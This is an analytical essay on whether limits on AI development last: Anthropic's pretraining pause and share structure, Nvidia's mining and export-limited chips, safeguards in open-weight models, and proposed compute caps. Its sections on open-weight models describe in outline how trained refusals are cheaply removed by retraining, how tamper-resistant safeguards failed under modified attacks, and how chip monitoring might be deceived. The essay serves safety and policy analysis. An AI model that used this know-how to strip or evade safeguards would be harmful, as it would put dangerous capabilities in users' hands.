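Outsiders cannot easily confirm that Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and they would be better placed than a whistleblower to check.

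### Why six weeks may buy only three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The group's model simulates a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. For this estimate, the group simulated a six-week delay to one pretraining run while the rest of the research continued. The results vary widely with the assumptions.

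A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a six-week delay can set a laboratory back by less than three days. Suppose the laboratory completes 100 units of research a day with its present model and would complete 107 with the next one. Over a 42-day delay, it completes 42 × 7 = 294 fewer units than it would have with the new model. Once it has that model, it can make up the difference in 294 / 107 ≈ 2.7 days. The setback is small because the researchers keep working during the delay and lose only the new model's extra help.

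The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the simulation because it applies again to every new model. If Anthropic repeated the wait throughout the period of rapid improvement, Lifland expects it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Later waits delay progress more than earlier ones. Going 14 days without a model that would double the speed of research loses seven days of progress at the new speed, whereas going without one that would add 7% loses less than a day.

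In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in his September essay, had hoped pacing might provide.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a similar complaint without a simulation. He supposes that a dangerous level of ability is six generations of Claude away, so a 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days. He compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

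These estimates measure only how much later a capability arrives, but the pretraining delay was also meant to allow time for security work. Nobody can steal a model that does not exist yet, so six more weeks of that work could matter even if the model's abilities arrive almost on schedule. Still, the delay looks like an inefficient way to postpone dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic could release its next product six weeks late and reach those capabilities only three days later.

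### Who could overrule a pledge

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, raising $81 billion. The new shareholders have almost no say in whether the company postpones its next product, even if they object.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, describes two bodies that share control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. However many shares ordinary shareholders buy, they have at most 49.9% of that vote, so they would lose even if all of them voted to end a delay.

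Ordinary shareholders could have more influence if the founders disagreed. When most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A motion favoured by 60% of the ordinary votes would then pass. The founders might well disagree about a costly pause, although the board, not the shareholders, would normally decide whether to pause. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

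The trust does not have the final say either, because the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He also considers the trust well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Its four members in October were a health-charity executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may well be independent, but none of them built a career on judging when an AI model is too dangerous to train.

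Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This legally allows them to accept a loss for the sake of safety, but it does not oblige them to keep any particular pledge. The decision therefore rests with a few people, who could keep a pause despite investors' objections or drop it even if nobody outside the company wanted them to.

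### Pressure that voting control does not remove

Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) suggests that the structure could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns. It probably does, but the seven founders are large investors themselves. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $25.5 billion at the closing price on 30 November. All have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their financial incentive but doesn't remove it.

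Investors can also sell shares that give them no control, and a falling price would make it harder for the company to raise money and pay staff in stock. On the day of Amodei's announcement, the price rose by 15.9%. The rise is poor evidence that investors like delays, because other news may have moved the price, but it shows they did not panic.

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the leases equal more than six years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can afford a six-week delay, since by the same account it has $131 billion on hand. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because the company would still owe the lease payments even if its founders voted to pause.

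Customers can react within months. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing. He attributes the slowdown to competition from OpenAI, models that people disliked and objections to Anthropic's storage of customers' data. He also reads the filing as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI, which is the process the 14-day wait is meant to slow.

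Employees at leading AI companies have described the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the whole field. Leaders of these companies now make similar arguments. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

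Insulation from shareholders therefore removes only one source of pressure. It may explain why Anthropic could announce a delay eleven days after its shares began trading. OpenAI's slowdown earlier in the autumn also helped, but that advantage is unlikely to last.

### Whether a flexible pledge is worth having

One argument for flexible pledges is that they are more honest. If a company knows that it would not stop while its rivals continued, an absolute promise misleads the public and may persuade governments that they need not act. With a conditional promise, they at least know when voluntary restraint will end. Conditional promises may also work better for cooperation if, as in the stag hunt argument, each company would hold back provided that the others did.

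Amodei argues that companies can improve one another's conduct without binding promises. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the pract 
ices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by competing to lead, Anthropic pushes other companies both to improve their safety practices and to build superintelligence sooner.

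Anthropic's record gives some support to the defenders of flexibility. The company announced no pause while its pledge to pause was in force, but it delayed training after dropping the pledge. So a policy's wording is a poor guide to what a company will do, at least while delays are moderately expensive.

But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. The 2023 policy required a pause unless the company had adequate protections, whereas under the new assurance it would have to pause only if its leaders lost confidence in the whole project. People who have spent years on a project and hold stakes in it worth billions of dollars may be slow to reach that conclusion.

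On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited its decision to drop its commitment to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. But they agree that its actions do not match its warnings, which is awkward for the company because Mowshowitz found a plan much like the one they describe in its own filing.

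Lifland objects that no single company can do enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right, Anthropic's pledge would not be enough even if the company kept it perfectly.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives published promises a little legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The law makes it harder to break a promise secretly, but a developer can still withdraw one by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

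Anthropic's decision in January will be better evidence of how it responds to commercial pressure than its original decision to delay. By then its rivals may have moved ahead, and the company will have to judge whether its security and alignment have improved enough to start training. Its announcement set no public standard for that judgment.

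## Limits built into chips and downloadable models

Anthropic can reconsider its pause in January because its models still run on computers it controls. A company that sells a chip or publishes a model's parameters gives up that control. Users can study the limit for as long as they like, and the company cannot watch them or take the product back. How long the limit lasts then depends largely on whether the restricted ability is missing from the product or only blocked.

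### Nvidia's brake on Ethereum mining

In early 2021, Ethereum still relied on miners, who competed with gamers for graphics cards. These cards do many simple calculations at once, which suits both video games and Ethereum's mining puzzle. Miners could outbid gamers because a card earned them money every day.

Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics cards, tried to make one of them less attractive to miners. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021), Nvidia announced that the new RTX 3060, on sale from 25 February, would detect Ethereum mining and do it at about half speed, while running games normally. It later called this feature Lite Hash Rate, after "hash rate", the measure of mining speed.

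Suppose a card costs $800, earns $6 a day from mining and uses $1 of electricity a day. It pays for itself in 160 days. At half speed, with the same electricity bill, it earns $2 a day after electricity and takes 400 days to pay for itself. The limit made the card a worse investment for miners, but they could still use it.

Nvidia said it wanted the cards to reach gamers, but it also had a commercial reason for the limit. It launched a separate range for miners at the same time that could not display graphics, so miners could not later resell those products to gamers in competition with new cards. Nvidia therefore had little reason to lift the limit, and the pressure to remove it came from customers.

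Nvidia itself caused the first failure. Before the launch, a spokesman had said that the limit depended on a secure check between the driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and its firmware. Within weeks of the launch, Nvidia released a test version of the driver that removed the limit from most RTX 3060 cards, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. Nvidia admitted the mistake in mid-March, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported, and introduced a revised limit. But it could not recall copies of the driver that people had already downloaded.

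In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to most of its range. That August NiceHash, a mining software company, found a way to restore about 70% of full speed. In the example above, this would cut the payback time from 400 days to 250. On 7 May 2022 NiceHash announced that it could restore full speed on all the limited cards except two models (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, 2022). By 19 May people had partly or fully defeated all three versions of the limit (Harmer, *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*, 2022).

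Apart from Nvidia's mistake, the limit held fully for about six months and partly for another nine. Few miners could have defeated it themselves. One program that promised to remove it turned out to be malware, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. But once NiceHash had a working method, every customer could download it. This fits the prediction that a limit in a chip will hold against most buyers until one of them finds a method that others can copy.

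The effect on prices is much harder to establish. Ether lost more than half its value between mid-May and late June 2021, just as Nvidia was extending the limit, so either could have caused any fall in miners' demand. The final bypass should have raised card prices by making the cards more valuable to miners, but The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) noted that prices had been falling steadily since at least the start of that year. Income from mining probably affected prices more than the limit did. Four months after the full bypass, Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, and the limit no longer had a purpose.

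### Chips redesigned to fit export rules

Nvidia made other limited chips because of US export rules. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, on the grounds that China could use them for military purposes. A chip needed a licence if it passed two thresholds, which eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives as:

- a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips
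- 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

The rule covered the speed of the links between chips because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both thresholds, and the company had expected $400 million of sales to China in one quarter, according to Fortune (2023).

A chip needed a licence only if it passed both thresholds, so Nvidia only had to bring its chips below one of them. It made a version called the A800, which had slower links to other chips, at 400 GB/s, but the same computing speed. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test (Euronews, 2022). It later made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100.

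The slower links cut data exchange speed by a third, but they slow the chips' overall work by less, because exchanging data takes up only part of the time. Suppose each chip calculates for 8 seconds and then exchanges 1,200 GB of data. The exchange takes 2 seconds at 600 GB/s and 3 seconds at 400 GB/s, so the whole cycle takes 11 seconds instead of 10. Skilled programmers can reduce the difference further by letting chips calculate while they exchange data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, and wrote its own communication software to make better use of the links.

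In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, dropped the link test. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this test, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The new rules relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The old arithmetic threshold was equivalent to 4,800 TPP (600 × 8). The A800 could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 4,992 TPP, so it now needed a licence regardless of its link speed.

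The bureau also added a test of performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could avoid the TPP limit by selling two small chips in place of one large one. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres is below the TPP limit of 4,800, but its density is 8, above the new threshold of 5.92. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* says the density test is meant to "preempt future workarounds". It justifies the controls by citing uses of AI in military planning, logistics and electronic warfare.

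A second, lower set of thresholds covered less powerful but still useful chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, it began at 2,400 TPP for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 TPP for those with at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just short of both. It had fast links again, because the rules no longer measured them. It also had fast memory, which helps a chip run a trained model.

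Nvidia redesigned its chips to make the best product the government's limit still allowed, while the limit stayed the same or became stricter. But the second redesign gave up far more performance than the first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, the most capable chip in the same family. A rule based on raw performance left Nvidia less room than one that a chip could avoid with slower links.

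Nobody seems to have published a way to restore the speed that Nvidia removed from these export chips. The mining cards were different because they still needed their full power for games, so NiceHash could recover it for mining. Nvidia could remove the extra speed from an export chip for every task, so people who wanted more speed had to get a different chip.

### Permission to sell stronger chips

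In 2025 the US government began changing the limit. In April it stopped sales of the H20, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. That summer it agreed to license the chip again in return for 15% of the revenue. President Trump made a much larger concession on 8 December, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a 25% share. The H200 would be the first chip in its family that Nvidia could sell there unmodified, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*. Lawmakers objected that developers were using the H200 to build frontier AI with military applications.

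The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, put the decision into a rule. Chips above the 2023 thresholds still needed a licence, but if they had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, the bureau would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the level at which the 2023 rule required a licence.

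The rule let Nvidia ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it had shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and buyers had to stop unauthorised customers from using the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the change would protect the benefits of US leadership in AI. In the bureau's press release (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

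Commercial pressure contributed to this change. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months to sell the H200. The payment also gave the government a share in the sales it was supposed to restrict. Money may not have decided the matter, since officials also wanted China to depend on American technology, but an enforcer is less reliable when it earns more by lifting a limit. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

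Nvidia had US permission to sell H200s to China but had sold none by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Chinese government wanted companies to buy domestic chips and restricted imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of the roughly 100,000 chips that the US had licensed for each company had to stay outside mainland China.

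Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. So Nvidia's lobbying had raised the American limit, but the Chinese government then kept most of the chips out.

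| Date | What the US government did | Nvidia's chip for China | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences above 600 GB/s and 4,800 TPP combined | A800 and H800, with slower links | New limit, then redesign |
| October 2023 | Dropped the link test and added density | H20, with much less arithmetic | Tighter limit, then redesign |
| April 2025 | Stopped H20 sales | None | Tighter limit |
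| Summer 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 for 15% of revenue | H20 | Relaxation |
| January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case approval below 21,000 TPP | H200, unmodified | Relaxation |
| November 2026 | Required licences for large-scale remote use by Chinese companies | None; H200 shipments stopped | Tighter limit |

### Renting and smuggling

A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent one in another country. The US government issued a rule to restrict this in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) in total, according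 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

This loophole seems to have been worth much more to Nvidia than direct sales to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cost the company between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Four quarters of licensed H200 sales at October's rate would come to $9.6 billion, less than a quarter of the lower figure. Nvidia's interim chief executive said demand for newer chips elsewhere would make up for the loss. If so, the company can afford the limit as long as it has more orders than it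 can fill.

Smuggling was another way round the limit, though nobody has established its scale. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, reports that a new Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after the US extended its controls to every company headquartered in China. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without needing a licence. Huang told senators on 3 December that he had not known at the time of any diversion by Megaspeed. They could not get him to say how many chips the company had received.

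Technopolis News goes further and says that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed the company to sell to China. A lawyer it quotes suggests that the training may have happened in data centres abroad. The report doesn't explain what the signs are, so it is weak evidence about any particular model. But it is consistent with the assumption behind the November rule that Chinese developers had been getting computing power that the limits on exported chips were meant to deny them.

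Congress may make the limit harder to relax. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported growing support for several bills, including one that would require companies to track advanced chips after selling them. McGuire expects Congress to pass another bill by the end of the year, which would bar sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Lobbying the president would no longer be enough to lift that restriction early.

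### Why refusals come off and missing knowledge does not come back

DeepSeek published the weights of the V3 model it had trained on H800s, as many Chinese developers do with their best models. An open-weight model is even harder to recall than a chip, because anyone who downloads it can make perfect copies.

Most of a downloadable model's safeguards resemble the limit built into Nvidia's mining cards. A model learns facts during pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Later training teaches it to refuse certain requests. This training mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge, which remains in the parameters. People who have the parameters can remove the refusals fairly cheaply, and the model usually keeps its other abilities.

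If the model never learned the facts, removing its restrictions can't reveal them. Someone who wants them has to find suitable text, which may be scarce or hard for a non-expert to recognise, and train the model on it. That person is closer to the position of a company with an H20 chip, which has to get the missing computing power elsewhere.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full collection of text and others on a version without documents related to biological threats. To filter the text, they searched for suspicious terms and then used a small AI model to classify the documents that the search flagged. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

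The filtered models scored close to chance on questions that stood in for dangerous biological knowledge, and they did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the filtered models resisted substantially through 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text. Safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few dozen steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

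That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is a small amount of training. The original models learned from about 550 billion, so the attack used roughly 0.05% as much text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One modern AI chip can do that in less than a day. A well-funded group might therefore still succeed, but the result shows that it would need a good collection of specialist text and some skill, neither of which is needed to remove a refusal.

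The study also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave the model a search tool. This is a serious weakness because developers increasingly sell models that search the web and read documents. Combining filtering with other safeguards helped against some attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

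Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Making biological weapons depends partly on specialist facts that a developer can leave out of the training data. Skill at finding software flaws probably grows out of ordinary programming ability, and developers can't filter out code if they want to sell a coding model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small by the standards of 2026. A larger model might learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or work out the missing facts from general biology.

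### Other attempts to make safeguards last

Researchers have also tried to make models that resist retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues repeatedly simulated attacks during training and adjusted the model to withstand them. They reported that the model's safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the attack, in some cases only a different random order of the training examples, made the safeguards fail. The defenders had tested against the attacks they expected, as Nvidia had with its mining cards.

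A newer method deals with dangerous documents that a filter misses. If a filter catches 99% of a million such documents, the model still trains on the other 10,000. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let the model train on everything but steered what it learned from documents marked as dangerous into a separate set of parameters, which they then deleted. Unmarked dangerous documents tended to affect the same parameters, so the deletion also removed some of what the model had learned from them.

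In one test, researchers removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took seven times as many retraining steps as it did when a standard method had removed it after training. But the model had only 254 million parameters, and the test used ordinary biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers' method, like filtering, does not stop a user from supplying the missing information.

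Storing certain biology knowledge in separate parameters has a commercial advantage over filtering it out of the training data. A developer could train one model, keep the complete version for vetted scientists, and publish the version without those parameters. With filtering, a company that wanted to sell the missing knowledge to pharmaceutical firms would have to train a second model. Customers who want that knowledge are the main source of pressure against either method.

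Competition between open developers also weakens filtering, because any one of them can skip it, and users who want the missing knowledge need only one unfiltered model.

When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it took this into account. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker might achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. This was a sensible test, and stricter than checking whether the model refuses harmful requests. But the comparison with existing open models has the same flaw as the exceptions for careless rivals in the companies' safety policies, because many small increases in danger can add up.

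### How long a limit on closed models lasts

A restriction found only in closed models no longer stops determined users once an open model can do what it blocks. The restriction lasts roughly as long as an open model takes to catch up with a closed one, plus the time someone then takes to remove the open model's safeguards. Trained refusals can be removed in very little time, so nearly all the protection comes from the time the open model takes to catch up.

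Estimates of g have varied. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it estimated the average gap at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. Some of the apparent narrowing may come from the change in method. In late 2026 the best open models are mostly Chinese and still some months behind the best closed models available to the public.

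If the gap is three to six months, an ability that a company restricts in April reaches people with a suitable open model between about July and October. On these figures, the defenders who got early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had three to six months to repair their software. That can be enough time to fix a known flaw in a widely used program, but not to replace old equipment in every hospital and power station.

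The company can restrict its next model too. If it keeps doing so, the newest abilities are always out of general reach, while older ones become available one after another. A restriction on closed models therefore delays general access to each ability by a few months, and the company has to renew the restriction with each new model.

These dates could be wrong in either direction. Tests measure general ability, and an open model that matches a closed one at mathematics may be well behind it at finding software flaws. Developers can also train their models to do well on popular tests, which makes the gap look smaller than it is in real work. But an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the task, even if better ones exist.

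Leaving a closed model for an open one also costs more than leaving a blockchain, where a split gives every user the same coins on both chains for free. The largest open models need expensive servers, although many companies rent them out. Most people will not switch to avoid an occasional refusal, so a restriction on a closed model can keep preventing casual misuse long after it has stopped working against experts.

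Export controls may also affect the gap, because most of the leading open models come from companies that those controls target. If the November rule cuts Chinese developers off from rented chips, their models could fall further behind, and restrictions on closed American models would last longer. If the developers find other chips, or learn to do more with the ones they have, as DeepSeek did, the gap will stay short. How long Anthropic's biology block lasts therefore depends partly on customs officers in Hong Kong and data centres in Malaysia, which Anthropic doesn't control.

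## Whether the blockchain evidence applies to AI compute caps

A restriction on a finished model lasts only until an open model catches up. A compute cap would act earlier, by stopping anyone from training the more capable model at all. Bitcoin's block size limit outlasted a campaign by most of the industry to double it, so perhaps a cap on training could survive a similar campaign. That argument needs five premises:

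1. Lifting a compute cap would require the consent of many parties.
2. Outsiders could see a breach and reject what it produced.
3. Anyone who left the arrangement would destroy much of the value they hoped to gain.
4. Commercial pressure on the cap would be about as strong as the pressure on Bitcoin's limit.
5. The number in the rule measures the thing that people want to limit.

If all five hold, a compute cap should last about as well as Bitcoin's limit has.

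### How many parties would have to agree

Raising Bitcoin's limit without splitting the network requires nearly every miner, exchange and merchant to agree. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would cap AI compute. The treaty's council would begin with two governments, which could agree to raise the cap, and either could undo it by withdrawing.

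One advantage governments have over node operators is that each can bind every company in its territory. But national politics may not add many vetoes. A US president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, yet George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. A treaty of this kind is easier to leave than to join, so the first premise looks false for the cap that Scher and colleagues propose.

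### Seeing and rejecting a breach

A full node can check a block's size from the block itself, but a finished AI model carries no reliable record of how much computing power was used to train it. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the chips. The draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

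*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways this could fail. Smuggled chips leave no records, governments may refuse to open military data centres, and owners may find ways to deceive the monitoring equipment. Barnett, who also helped to write the draft treaty, still thinks governments could track chips if they start soon. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Detecting a very large training run therefore seems feasible, though it would never be as easy or certain as checking a block.

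Rejecting the result is much harder. When full nodes discard Ada's oversized block, her reward becomes worthless, but a banned model would work just as well after inspectors discovered it. It could run on a few chips, and the parameters of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk. Nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A compute cap therefore has to prevent breaches, whereas Bitcoin's nodes only have to make them unprofitable.

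### What leaving would cost

A coin is worth little unless other people want it, which is why Bitcoin Cash lost most of its value relative to bitcoin. An AI model's usefulness doesn't depend on other users in the same way. A model that can write software can still do so after its owner leaves a treaty. Leaving might even be most advantageous when everyone else stays, because the country that left would be the only one still improving its models.

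The best reply is that states can penalize those who abandon a compute cap. The draft treaty provides for sanctions, export controls and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a dangerous project. Bitcoin's defenders had no police or customs officers to enforce its limits. Because so few factories make advanced chips, a coalition could also cut off most countries' supply.

This would work less well against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If either country left, the other would respond mainly by racing again, and that threat deters only a government that fears the race, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt. So states could make the third premise true for most countries, but perhaps not for the United States and China, which matter most.

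### The size of the pressure and who resisted it

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure is more than $100 million a day. Bitcoin users would have paid $20 million a day in December 2017, when the average fee passed $50, if the network had carried 400,000 transactions a day. Anthropic alone now spends five times as much on computing, and Bitcoin's fees stayed that high only briefly.

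The comparison exaggerates the pressure on a training cap, since Anthropic spends much of its money running models it has already trained. But several other companies spend on a similar scale, and governments want advanced AI for military reasons that never applied to block size.

Bitcoin's block size limit also had wealthy defenders. In November 2017, about 16.7 million coins existed, worth roughly $130 billion at almost $8,000 each. Many owners valued bitcoin because no group could easily change its rules, including the cap on the number of coins. *Some reflections on the Bitcoin block size war* explains that small-block supporters feared bitcoin would lose this advantage forever if miners and large companies could push changes through. Holders who agreed had a financial reason to resist even a sensible increase in block size. AI compute caps lack this source of support because they have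 no coin that rises in price when the cap holds.

A compute cap might still benefit some companies commercially. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 100 times the maximum in the draft treaty, which would let existing models keep running. Their owners would have products that no newcomer could lawfully match, and they could stop paying to train successors.

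One of those owners has already asked for a shared limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei wants an exemption from competition law so that companies can coordinate on safety. But Anthropic has also signed leases that only make sense if its business keeps growing quickly, so its interest in a cap is much less secure than a bitcoin holder's interest in stable rules.

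### How a FLOP limit loosens by itself

A FLOP limit is less stable than a limit in megabytes. A megabyte holds as much data today as it did in 2017, although SegWit let Bitcoin's blocks carry more than one. A FLOP limit counts the arithmetic used in training, but the danger comes from what the model can do, and better methods and data produce a more capable model with the same arithmetic.

Suppose a law caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, and training efficiency improves threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what 3ᵗ × 10²⁵ FLOP would have achieved at the start. It matches an old run of 10²⁶ FLOP when 3ᵗ = 10, so

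t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The cap has then become ten times looser, although nobody has voted to raise it or broken it.

The threefold-a-year estimate is probably too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. This estimate covers every stage of training and includes the benefits of better data, so it comes closest to measuring what developers could do under a cap. At tenfold a year, developers could achieve under the same cap what took ten times as much compute a year earlier.

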